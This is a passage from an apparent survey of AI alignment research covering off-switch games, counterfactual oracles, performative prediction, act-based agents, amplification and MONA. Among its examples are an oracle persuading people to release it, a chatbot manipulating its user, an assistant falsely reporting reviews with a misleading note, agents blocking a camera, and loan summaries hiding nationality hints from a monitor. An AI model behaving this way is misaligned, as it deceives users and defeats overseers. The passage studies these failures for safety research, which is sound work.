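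*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement as being over whether this behaviour is a feature or a bug. The two sides' theorems and examples are compatible, since Milli and colleagues prove that disobedience helps when the AI's model is right, while Carey shows how much harm it can do when the model is wrong. Carey's argument is stronger for an off switch, which is meant to work when other safeguards have failed. He recommends a small shutdown module that can override the AI, that is simple enough to verify separately, and that the AI has no incentive to remove. He thinks such a system could still be designed within the cooperative framework.

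Carey returned to the problem with Everitt in *Human Control*, this time using causal influence diagrams. Carey and Everitt prove that a cooperative AI shuts down whenever it should if four conditions hold:

- It can work out the human's preferences from what it observes.
- Its decision determines whether it actually shuts down.
- The human never requests an unnecessary shutdown.
- The AI knows what the human has observed, apart from her preferences.

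A system that shuts down at the right times may still not follow instructions. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the user really wants and does the opposite of what it was told. It stops when it should, but a user who only wanted to be obeyed would have no control over it.

How far an AI should obey a shutdown request may depend on the circumstances, so *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to them. It also drops an earlier requirement that an AI never try to cause its own shutdown, since an AI whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown.

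### When neither side sees everything

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a user wants to delete some files and an AI obtains code to do it. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, while the AI knows whether the code is for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

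| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The user and the AI do better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best policy, the AI therefore acts without asking the user half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and it shares her goals exactly.

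If one side knows everything the other knows, it can safely make the decision alone. When each side knows something the other doesn't, Garber and colleagues found that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often. A limited communication channel can have the same effect. They also assume that the AI loses nothing by asking, which earlier work had shown to be necessary for the original result.

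An AI that shares the human's goals may also hide things from her. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, use "assistance game" as a more general name for the cooperative game and find three reasons for this:

- The AI may need to send a message and have no better way to do it than by changing what the human sees.
- The human may make more mistakes with complete information than with less.
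- Hiding information may make the human's choice reveal more about her preferences.

The last reason is that direct learning leaves an assistant with an incentive to withhold information from people so that their choices reveal more about their preferences. Suppose one train is both cheaper and more comfortable than another. Every traveller picks it, so a booking assistant learns nothing from the choice about how they weigh price against comfort. If the assistant hides how comfortable the cheaper train is, travellers who care most about comfort may pick the other one. They then have a worse journey, while the assistant learns something it can use for later bookings.

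Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears if the human plays optimally or can simply tell the AI her preferences. The second remedy is easier to build, and suggests that designers should give people a direct way to say what they want. They also prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the AI's policy as a whole does not interfere, but this pair may require the human to communicate unnaturally.

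### Solving larger games

For years the cooperative game was mostly a theoretical tool because it is hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2016 that it reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker, who tells each player how to act. The robot then needs to remember only the current state and its beliefs about θ. But the number of that decision-maker's options grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows θ. The method also works with models of humans who are not rational. In the larger games it made solvable, the human still taught and the robot learned from the teaching.

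Most of the games researchers had solved were tiny. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work used small gridworlds, at most about ten possible reward parameters, and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons. The paper builds on methods for playing large games and modelling human behaviour to scale the approach to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, though the approach still needs a good model of the human.

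Methods that work well in practice also had no proof that they find the best policies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) addresses this gap by looking for special cases, since finding the best pair of policies is computationally intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing. For one class, communication games, it proposes a way for the two players to learn separately, with one changing its behaviour more steadily than the other.

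## Oracles and self-fulfilling predictions

The schemes described so far try to give an AI system a good goal to pursue in the world. Another approach is to build an oracle, a system that only answers questions. A trader might ask it for next week's share price, or a doctor for a diagnosis, and people then decide what to do. If the oracle earns reward for correct answers, nobody has to teach it what humans want.

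An oracle's answers still affect the world. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it from confinement. If escape brings the maximum reward, the oracle will give that answer.

### When the answer cannot change the label

In supervised learning, a system learns from questions that come with correct answers, called labels. For example, the question could be a photograph and the label the name of the object in it. In the 2019 diagram by Everitt and colleagues, the system sees the question and chooses an answer A. The state S contains the label, and the reward R depends on whether the answer matches the label. The diagram has arrows from A and S to R, but none from A to S.

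The only directed path from the answer to the reward is therefore the single arrow between them. By the path criterion, the graph rules out an instrumental control incentive on the state, so the system can increase its reward only by matching the label. Theorem proving has the same structure, because a program can check a proposed proof. Act-based agents, covered in the next section, also have this structure.

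Once a system trained this way is deployed, its answers may affect the label, but Everitt and colleagues expect it to keep acting as if its answers had no effect.

### Adding the arrow from answer to world

Sometimes the label depends on events that happen after people have read the answer. The diagram then needs an arrow from A to S, which creates the path A → S → R and can give the system an incentive to influence the world. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. The prediction drives the company into bankruptcy, and the system gets full reward for being right.

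A forecast can also make itself wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of an app that predicts which route will be fastest. So many drivers then take that route that it becomes congested. Researchers call both cases performative prediction.

Suppose an oracle must predict whether a bank will fail or survive this month, and gets a reward of 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong. If it announces "fail", depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.95. If it announces "survive", or nobody reads the answer, the bank survives with probability 0.9.

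| Answer | Chance of being right if people read it | Chance of being right if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| "Fail" | **0.95** | 0.1 |
| "Survive" | 0.9 | **0.9** |

An oracle that maximises the accuracy of its published answers will announce "fail". The announcement raises the bank's chance of failing from 10% to 95%, which makes "fail" a slightly more accurate answer than "survive". The bank probably will fail once people have read the forecast, so the forecast isn't a lie. An oracle rewarded only for accurate answers that nobody reads will answer "survive".

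The accuracy-maximising oracle has an instrumental control incentive on the bank's fate. If it answered "fail" but the bank fared as it would have after "survive", the oracle's expected reward would drop from 0.95 to 0.1.

The incentive doesn't always lead to a harmful answer. If announcing "fail" made the bank fail with probability 0.85, the oracle would do better by announcing "survive". The formula would still indicate an incentive, because combining the answer "survive" with the outcome that follows "fail" would lower the expected reward from 0.9 to 0.15. The oracle announces whichever outcome it can make most predictable, and the graph doesn't show which outcome that is.

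### Rewarding only unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if it expected nobody to read the answer. The procedure is as follows:

1. A person asks about a quantity F that a machine can measure later, such as a share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A random event E, called an erasure, occasionally hides the answer from everyone.
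4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward for accuracy, S(F, o), is a proper scoring rule. This means that a forecaster who cannot influence F gets the highest expected score by reporting what it really expects. One example is −(F − o)², which penalises the squared error. The oracle's expected reward is

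$$\mathbb{E}[I_E\,S(F,o)] = P(E)\;\mathbb{E}[S(F,o)\mid E]$$

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. During an erasure, F does not depend on o because nobody has read it. The best answer is therefore E[F | E], the value the oracle expects if its answer stays hidden. If the procedure hides one answer in a hundred, the bank oracle's expected reward is 0.009 for "survive" and 0.001 for "fail". An answer that persuades people to release the oracle earns nothing, because the oracle gets no reward whenever people read its answer.

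The oracle must not have information in advance about whether its answer will be erased. Any answer that people read earns a reward of 0, so an oracle with that information would have no incentive to make those answers accurate.

In their earlier 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues draw one diagram for when people read the oracle's answer and another for when they don't. In the first, the reward is always 0, so no arrows lead into it. In the second, no arrow leads from the answer to the world. The second diagram still allows the older, broader intervention incentive on the world, but neither allows an instrumental control incentive.

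Drawing two diagrams matters because a single diagram with an extra node for the erasure would need every arrow that is active in either case, including A → S and S → R. The path criterion would then allow the incentive, although these two arrows are never active at the same time.

In their later comparison, Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem with a twin network, which has one copy of the world state for the actual world and another for a counterfactual world where nobody reads the answer:

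- **Actual world:** A → S. People read the answer and react to it, but S has no arrow to the reward.
- **Counterfactual world:** A → R′ and S′ → R′. The reward R′ compares the answer with S′, which the answer cannot affect.

This removes the second arrow from the path A → S → R. The oracle still influences the actual world, but that influence no longer affects its reward.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning, so users always get an answer. But the forecast then depends on how well the system can model what people would do without the forecast.

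### What the method costs

The oracle learns only when its answer is erased. If one answer in a hundred is erased, 10,000 questions yield about 100 scored answers, and each can be scored only after the outcome is known. Erasing more answers provides more training data but leaves users without an answer more often. Armstrong and O'Rourke partly offset this shortage of training data by asking several questions at once, so that one erasure produces several scores.

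Users also have to be careful about what they do during an erasure. If they ask a second oracle the same question, the first may anticipate this and forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. An answer about whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone would test the treatment during an erasure, because otherwise the automated system has no result to score the answer against.

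The other drawback is that the forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the profits were 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When investors saw it, a company's profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. For the most profitable company, the correct counterfactual prediction is 25, but publishing it raises the profit to 32.5. If investors had seen a prediction of 43.75 instead, the profit would have matched it.

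Some questions call for a forecast of what would happen if the forecast were not published. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that someone who asks about future dangers wants warnings that lead people to prevent them. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published warnings would have a reason to avoid useful ones, because a warning becomes inaccurate when people prevent the danger.

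Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a short list of answers that people believe are safe. People read every answer, and every answer receives a reward, so there is no shortage of training data. But the path A → S → R remains. A short list may prevent an oracle from persuading people to release it, but a self-fulfilling prediction needs only two possible answers, as in the bank example. They therefore recommend questions whose best answer does not change when an answer is published. The bank question fails this test because the best answer is "survive" if no answer is published and "fail" if one is.

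### Trusting the scoring system

The argument for counterfactual oracles assumes that the automated scoring system works. A reader of the 2019 comparison objected that this assumption hides two difficult problems: making the system impossible to manipulate, and making it measure the right quantity. One of the paper's authors agreed that the argument is valid only if both problems are solved. Armstrong and O'Rourke had themselves stated the assumption that the system can't be manipulated.

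The arrow from the answer A to the reward R stands for a physical machine M that reads the answer and calculates a score. Drawing M separately gives the path A → M → R, which shows that the oracle could have an incentive to influence the machine. An oracle may be able to do little with a single number, but a long text answer could exploit a bug in the program that reads it.

Erased answers also have to stay secret. In the bank example, occasional leaks make no difference, because "fail" becomes the better answer only if more than 94% of erased answers leak. Leaks are also riskier when answers are text, because an oracle could give the right forecast and add a message meant to persuade anyone who saw it to release the oracle. If escape brought full reward, even a rare leak would make the message worth adding.

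### Forecasts that stay true once published

Later researchers asked whether a better scoring rule could make published forecasts accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after publication. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI announces a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers' reactions make the actual probability

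$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%, so any of these forecasts would be accurate. Suppose the AI minimises its expected squared error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0.

| Announced probability | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
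| 100% | 94.6% | **0.054** |

The oracle scores best by announcing that a run is certain, although this forecast is inaccurate and does the most damage to the bank. Its score is higher because an almost certain outcome is easier to predict, and the gain from making a run more likely outweighs the penalty for overstating its probability.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can fail in this way. Under such a rule, only the honest forecast gets the best score when forecasts don't influence outcomes. For questions with two possible outcomes, they can design a rule that brings the best forecast as close as they like to a fixed point, if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. But accuracy must then matter enormously more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds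 and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation of yes-or-no outcomes, and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model with audits.

Changing how the system learns can work better than changing the score. In one method that Oesterheld and colleagues discuss, the forecaster publishes a forecast, observes how often the event happens, and adjusts its next forecast to match that frequency, treating the frequency as fixed. This process can settle at a fixed point. In the bank-run example, a starting forecast of 50% leads to 47.6% and eventually to 10%, while 70% leads to 71.8% and eventually to 90%, so what happens to the bank depends on an arbitrary starting point. The path from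 forecast to score still exists, but the learning rule doesn't reward the forecaster for using it, as with decoupled approval in reward modelling.

Another approach is to ask for a forecast that is conditional on how people respond. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecast of many cases leads to social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing and many cases, so neither forecast can be right. But the forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few cases with it.

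Conditional forecasting works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the variable in the "if" clause, and nothing else affects both that variable and the outcome. For example, an oracle could forecast a bank's chance of failure with and without mass withdrawals. But if rumours of bad loans also cause withdrawals, and the rumours are often true, then withdrawals that happen despite a reassuring forecast are a sign of bad loans. The chance of failure given withdrawals therefore depends on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that an analyst who knows only the causal graph cannot be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists unless the graph rules out this kind of dependence.

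Conditional forecasts give the forecaster a new incentive to misreport, because it can influence which condition comes true. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example from earlier work. A decision-maker chooses between two actions, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 25% chance. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker picks the first action and the expected score is about −0.69. If it claims that the first action has only a 20% chance of success, the decision-maker picks the second, and the expected score rises to about −0.56 because the second action's result is easier to predict.

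Hudson removes this incentive by using at least two forecasters and scoring each on how much better it does than the others. Steering the decision-maker towards a more predictable action raises every forecaster's score equally, so none gains an advantage. The decision-maker can go by the most favourable forecast for each action. Then, if one forecaster understates the first action's chances, an honest rival's forecast still leads the decision-maker to pick that action, and the dishonest forecaster gets the lower score. The main theorem assumes that the forecasters know the true probabilities. In a toy experiment, training on relative scores also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, faster than removing the reward for manipulation did.

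Boeken and colleagues offer two other remedies. One adds the decision-maker's utility to the forecaster's score, which requires someone to specify that utility. The other scores the forecaster on the estimated difference between the forecast and the probabilities that result from it.

### Scientist AI

One way to try to avoid these problems is to train an oracle only on records of the past. It cannot change these, so the supervised-learning diagram holds throughout training. But Hudson warns that a system trained on historical data may still generalise to manipulating outcomes once it is in use and represents its own ability to influence them. Manipulation could also arise if the system searches for the forecast with the best expected score, or if developers or markets select systems whose forecasts come true.

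*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals in the world. The paper compares it to earlier oracle designs and notes that even a purely predictive system might be able to choose among several self-fulfilling forecasts. The proposal therefore requires every question to have a single correct probability, determined by the system's model of the world. The system would also keep no memory between questions. As with a counterfactual oracle, users could ask what would happen if someone immediately deleted the answer. No answer would actually have to be deleted, but if the imagined situation contradicted what the system had learned, the correct probability might be undefined.

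*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal further. Its Predictor learns from a fixed dataset that separates facts from people's claims about them. The effects of the Predictor's published forecasts must never influence its training. Developers may not even choose between saved versions of the Predictor by how well their published forecasts turned out, although they may include those outcomes in the data for a later Predictor. In the 2019 diagrams, this would leave the arrow from the answer to the world, with no arrow from the affected world back to the current Predictor's objective.

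Unlike a counterfactual oracle, the Predictor can take the effects of publication into account. Publishing a forecast counts as an intervention, and a published probability q should satisfy

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\, \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big)$$

Here Q(y | x) is the Predictor's probability for y given x, and Q̃ is the forecast that people see. In the bank-run example, 10%, 60% and 90% all satisfy the equation. A separate program, called the scaffold, chooses among them using explicit rules that people can audit. It could choose 10% because that is the safest of the three. If no probability satisfies the equation, the scaffold can publish one that comes close to satisfying it.

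Bengio and colleagues also want training to treat futures alike when the initial assumptions make them equally likely. They illustrate this with a number that moves one step left or right at a time. Any forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right comes true, so a forecaster could steer the number. A Predictor with this symmetry cannot steer it towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to treat −5 the same way. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

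Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group of Predictors with similar values of the training objective. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If the share were one in a million and training could increase it a hundredfold, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that both quantities should be small but does not measure them, so the theorem doesn't yet give a figure for any system.

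The theorem is about harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. It does not cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data, or the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one of several safeguards, to be used alongside partly independent controls. A single accurate forecast could still start a bank run, so safety in that case depends on the scaffold's rules for what to publish.

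## Act-based agents, imitation and iterated amplification

Oracles leave every decision to people. An act-based agent makes decisions itself, but it picks each action by estimating what its user would want it to do now, not by judging where the action will lead. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, introduced the term in 2015. Writing on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, Christiano describes three kinds:

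- **Approval-directed agents** take the action their user would approve of most.
- **Imitation learners** take the action their user would tell them to take.
- **Narrow value learners** take the action their user would prefer.

In chess, an ordinary reinforcement learning program plays the moves that win, while an approval-directed program plays the moves its user would rate highest. If the user plays poorly, the approval-directed program will too, however far ahead it can calculate. But mistakes in its model of the user should do less damage. Even a rough model is enough to predict that the user would disapprove of deception, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong long-term goal may have a reason to hide the error from the user.

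### Three versions of the diagram

Everitt and colleagues do not include a diagram of act-based agents in their 2019 comparison. They say only that these agents "share the same causal structure" as supervised learning, where the system's answer cannot affect the label. Whether that is right depends on where the reward comes from. The three diagrams below, and the conclusions about them, are not in the paper. In the diagrams, A is the agent's action, S′ is the state of the world afterwards and R is the reward.

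- **Matching a record:** A → R ← H. H is what a person did in the same situation, recorded before the agent acted.
- **Judging the proposal:** A → J → R. An overseer reads the proposed action and gives a judgement, J, before anything happens.
- **Judging the results:** A → S′ → J → R. The overseer waits to see what the action does.

Training has the structure of supervised learning only when the agent is rewarded for matching a record. When the overseer judges a proposal, the path from the agent's action to its reward runs through her but not through the world, so the graph allows an incentive to influence her judgement. When she judges results, the path runs through both the world and the overseer.

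For example, an online shop's assistant has to respond to a bad review. The owner has always sent a refund in the past. Phoning the customer would work better, but the owner doubts that. The assistant can also report the review as fake, although the review is honest, and can add a note to its proposal calling this "correcting inaccurate reviews". An owner who judges results looks only at the shop's average score a week later. The table shows the reward for each response, from 0 to 10.

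| | Matching a record | Judging the proposal | Judging the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a refund | **10** | 7 | 6 |
| Phone the customer | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Report the review as fake | 0 | 0 | **9** |
| Report it, with the misleading note | 0 | **8** | **9** |

The imitator sends a refund. Judging proposals would also lead to a refund if the assistant couldn't add the note, because the owner can see what is wrong with a false report. With the note, judging proposals leads to the false report. Judging results leads to the false report with or without the note. None of the three methods leads to the phone call, and the first two miss it because they rely on the owner's foresight.

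The reward can also come from a model trained on the owner's earlier ratings, with nobody reading the new proposal. Christiano's approval-directed agent works roughly this way, estimating the rating its overseer would give each action after long thought and taking the action with the highest estimate. The ratings are fixed before the agent acts, so the structure is again the same as in supervised learning, and the 2019 remark is right about this version. But if the owner would fall for the misleading note, an accurate model of her gives it an 8 and the agent still uses the note. As with a frozen reward model, the agent has no incentive to change her judgement but can still exploit her mistakes.

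The timing of the rating also matters. If the owner enters it after the action, the agent could take over her account and enter a 10. One defence is to define approval as the rating she would have given if the action had not happened. This is similar to a counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only for answers that nobody reads.

### One round of amplification

An act-based agent needs an overseer who is wise enough to judge its actions. Iterated amplification tries to provide one by letting a person consult copies of the agent. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* treats the two ideas as separate foundations of Christiano's work, so a reader can want approval-directed agents and still doubt that amplification will produce them.

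Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. In the notation of the 2019 comparison, one round works as follows:

1. A user has a hard question, Q: which design is better?
2. She breaks it into simpler questions, Q₁, Q₂ and so on. What would each design cost? Which passengers would it serve badly? What could go wrong?
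3. The current system, X_k, answers each of these separately.
4. She combines the answers into an overall answer, Â. This takes value judgements, such as how much disruption a cheaper design is worth.
5. Developers train a new system, X_{k+1}, to produce Â when it receives only Q.
6. X_{k+1} takes over the job of answering the simpler questions, and the next round begins.

At first the system's answers are useless and the user does all the work, but later she mostly coordinates. Christiano and colleagues hope that the final system will approximate a huge team of copies of her. For this to work, she and several copies of the system must together do better than one copy alone, though they need not be efficient.

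In the 2019 diagram, the reward for X_{k+1} depends on its own answer A and on the target Â:

$$A \to R \leftarrow \hat{A}$$

No arrow leads from A to Â, so by the path criterion X_{k+1} has no incentive to influence its target Â, the user or the earlier system X_k, and can gain only by matching the target. Everitt and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, which depends on X_k, rather than X_{k+1}, answering the simpler questions and on the user settling on Â without seeing A.

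Christiano and colleagues tested whether such training works. Their five tasks included finding the shortest path through a network and applying a permutation of 64 items up to 63 times. A hand-written algorithm took the user's place and split up the questions. The system learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm, depending on the task, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. The tasks could be split up cleanly, so the experiment does not show whether people can split up real questions this well. It also could not test whether the system would manipulate a human user, because an algorithm filled that role.

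### How the target can lose its independence

Reinforcement learning breaks the independence. Christiano and colleagues expect that many important applications will need it, with the user and X_k supplying a reward function that X_{k+1} learns to maximise. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) lists this kind of scheme separately as approval-based amplification and calls the original imitative amplification. When the user and X_k read and score the new system's answer, the diagram becomes A → J → R, with a path through the overseer. The overseer now includes X_k, so X_{k+1} could earn a high score for a transport plan by presenting the plan's costs in a format that X_k misreads.

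Independence can also fail over several rounds. X_{k+1}'s answers to simpler questions help produce the target for X_{k+2}. If these are separate systems with separate rewards, X_{k+1} gains nothing from this influence. But the 2018 experiments trained a single network continuously, on targets produced with the help of an average of its own recent versions, so its current answers shape its later targets. If it gave vague answers to the simpler questions, the combined answers might become vague too, and easier to predict.

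Ordinary supervised learning does not reward this strategy, because each update treats the current target as given. Other parts of the training process may reward it, however. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study systems that change their own future data. They call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learner behaves as though it did not, and they built two small tests to see what brings hidden incentives into the open:

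- **Prediction:** A program predicts two random numbers with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The honest answer is zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other exactly zero at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the other number's whole variance from the loss later.
- **Cooperation:** An agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating costs half a point now and brings an extra point at the next step. The agent's objective counts only the present step, so it should never cooperate.

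Plain gradient descent passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed, even though each learner was still short-sighted. The selection step favoured learners that had made their own data easier or their rewards higher.

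Q-learning sometimes failed without any selection step. In three of five runs, an agent that gave no weight to the future cooperated 80–90% of the time. The agent tended to repeat its moves, so it usually cooperated right after cooperating, and it credited the current move with the benefit of the previous one.

To address this, Krueger and colleagues keep moving learners between copies of the environment, so that another learner benefits from each investment. This greatly reduced the problem in both tests. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had improved accuracy but also made users' interests drift faster and further.

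A developer of an amplification scheme could add a selection step without noticing. Suppose a company trains ten versions of X for many rounds and keeps the one with the lowest final error. Each version learns by imitation, but the company's choice favors versions that made their own targets easier. An analyst who draws only one training update would miss the path this choice creates. The Predictor proposal closes a similar path with a rule against choosing between saved versions by how their published forecasts turned out.

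### What imitation leaves in place

When the target is independent, imitation removes the incentive to influence the world or the overseer, but the system still copies whatever the target contains. If the shop owner had reported honest reviews as fake whenever she was in a bad mood, her assistant would learn to do the same. In amplification, the target also includes the user's mistakes in splitting up questions and bad habits in combining answers.

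Small copying errors can grow from one level of questions to the next. Suppose a question at each level requires two answers from the level below, the user makes no mistakes herself, and a trained system reproduces its target correctly 99% of the time. If errors are independent and one wrong answer spoils the result, accuracy at level d is

$$0.99^{\,2^d-1}$$

This gives 99% at the first level, 93% at the third and 53% at the sixth. Christiano and colleagues saw a much milder version of the same effect. Their system was always slightly less accurate than its target, and the target for each deeper level was slightly less accurate than the system had been one level up. Checks can limit the loss of accuracy. For example, some of their decompositions compared answers and returned a question mark when the answers were inconsistent.

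A system can also acquire goals through imitation. *MONA* points out that language models learn to write coherent paragraphs even though their training rewards them for predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Looking ahead helps people write, so a model that imitates their writing well also looks ahead. Similarly, a system that imitates skilled negotiators would learn to bluff and to make early concessions to gain more later. In the training diagram, its utility is how well it matches the negotiators' recorded behaviour. Once the system is in use, a diagram with the negotiators' own goals as the utility may predict its behaviour better. An analyst could then infer little from the missing path in the training diagram about what the system does.

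*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* adds a safeguard to imitative amplification, in which the user and copies of the system inspect the model being trained whenever the model it is learning to imitate changes. This might catch an unwanted goal, but only if the inspectors can recognise it.

### Rewarding foreseen approval instead of results

MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains agents on judgements of proposals. In state s, the agent picks the action a that maximises

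$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent looks only one step ahead, so any longer-term planning must come from the overseer. An action that prepares a later cheat gets no credit for the cheat, though the causal path through the overseer remains.

*MONA* reports three tests in which researchers trained an ordinary agent and a MONA agent with the same rewards. The only difference in training was how far back each reward could reinforce earlier actions.

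| Task | What ordinary reinforcement learning taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write code that passes them | Easy tests that poor code passes | Lower training reward, but better code on separate tests |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hints about nationality in the summary | Decisions that do not depend on nationality |
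| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Push in one box |

The loan data were artificial. An applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time, so a score well above 70% was a sign of cheating. The ordinary agent scored higher than honest decisions could, while the MONA agent came close to the honest limit. When the researchers swapped the nationalities in the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

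The hints were subtle. For example, one applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary mentioned a low debt-to-income ratio when the applicant was Welsh, but said an otherwise identical English applicant had little disposable income. A monitor that penalised any reference to nationality found almost nothing. The penalty may not have caused the concealment, because the agent still used hints in one run where the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

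These tests support the diagram's prediction about cheating over several steps, but the settings were simple. The first two tasks had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024. For the programming task, the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that just lists the expected outputs. It also does not guarantee that an agent will never cheat over several steps, because a short-sighted agent may still end up doing so if the preparation for a cheat happens to earn reward by itself.

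Approval can bring back the path through the world even if the overseer doesn't wait for results. *MONA* considers an overseer who asks a prediction market how well an action will turn out. In the loan task, traders might notice the hint in a summary and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

Heath (2026) studied approval from an imperfect source in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath trained simple classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating, and used the difference between the two predictions as approval. The first two columns below come from data released with the original paper, and the last comes from Heath's best run.

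| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last column is weak evidence of safety. An agent that rarely finishes the task has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once.

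How much performance MONA loses depends on the approval. If r^A is the total reward that an expert would collect after the action, *MONA* proves that the agent does at least as well as the expert by the measured reward, whereas perfect imitation would only equal the expert. If the expert is optimal, so is the agent. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a condition for agents that add up scores for each step. Maximising the total guarantees the best outcome only if no action with a worse outcome has the highest total, even in a tie. A score based only on the latest observation can violate this condition by ignoring earlier evidence.

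Training an agent on an overseer's preferences can also make it worse at its task, even without deception. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that received a reward for the finished edit and a score from a judge for each step. After the 30th training update, the judge's scores kept rising while the reward for finished edits fell. The paper suggests that the agent overused habits the judge liked, such as inspecting the video and reflecting, which left too few steps for editing. Phasing out the judge's scores between updates 20 and 30 gave an average result of 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from rewarding only the finished edit.

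That agent still received credit for later rewards, so the experiment did not test MONA, but it does show that a path through the overseer can affect what an agent learns. The researchers could detect the problem because they had a separate measure of the finished edits, whereas MONA is most useful for tasks where no such measure can be trusted.

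## Debate before a human judge, and collections of AI services

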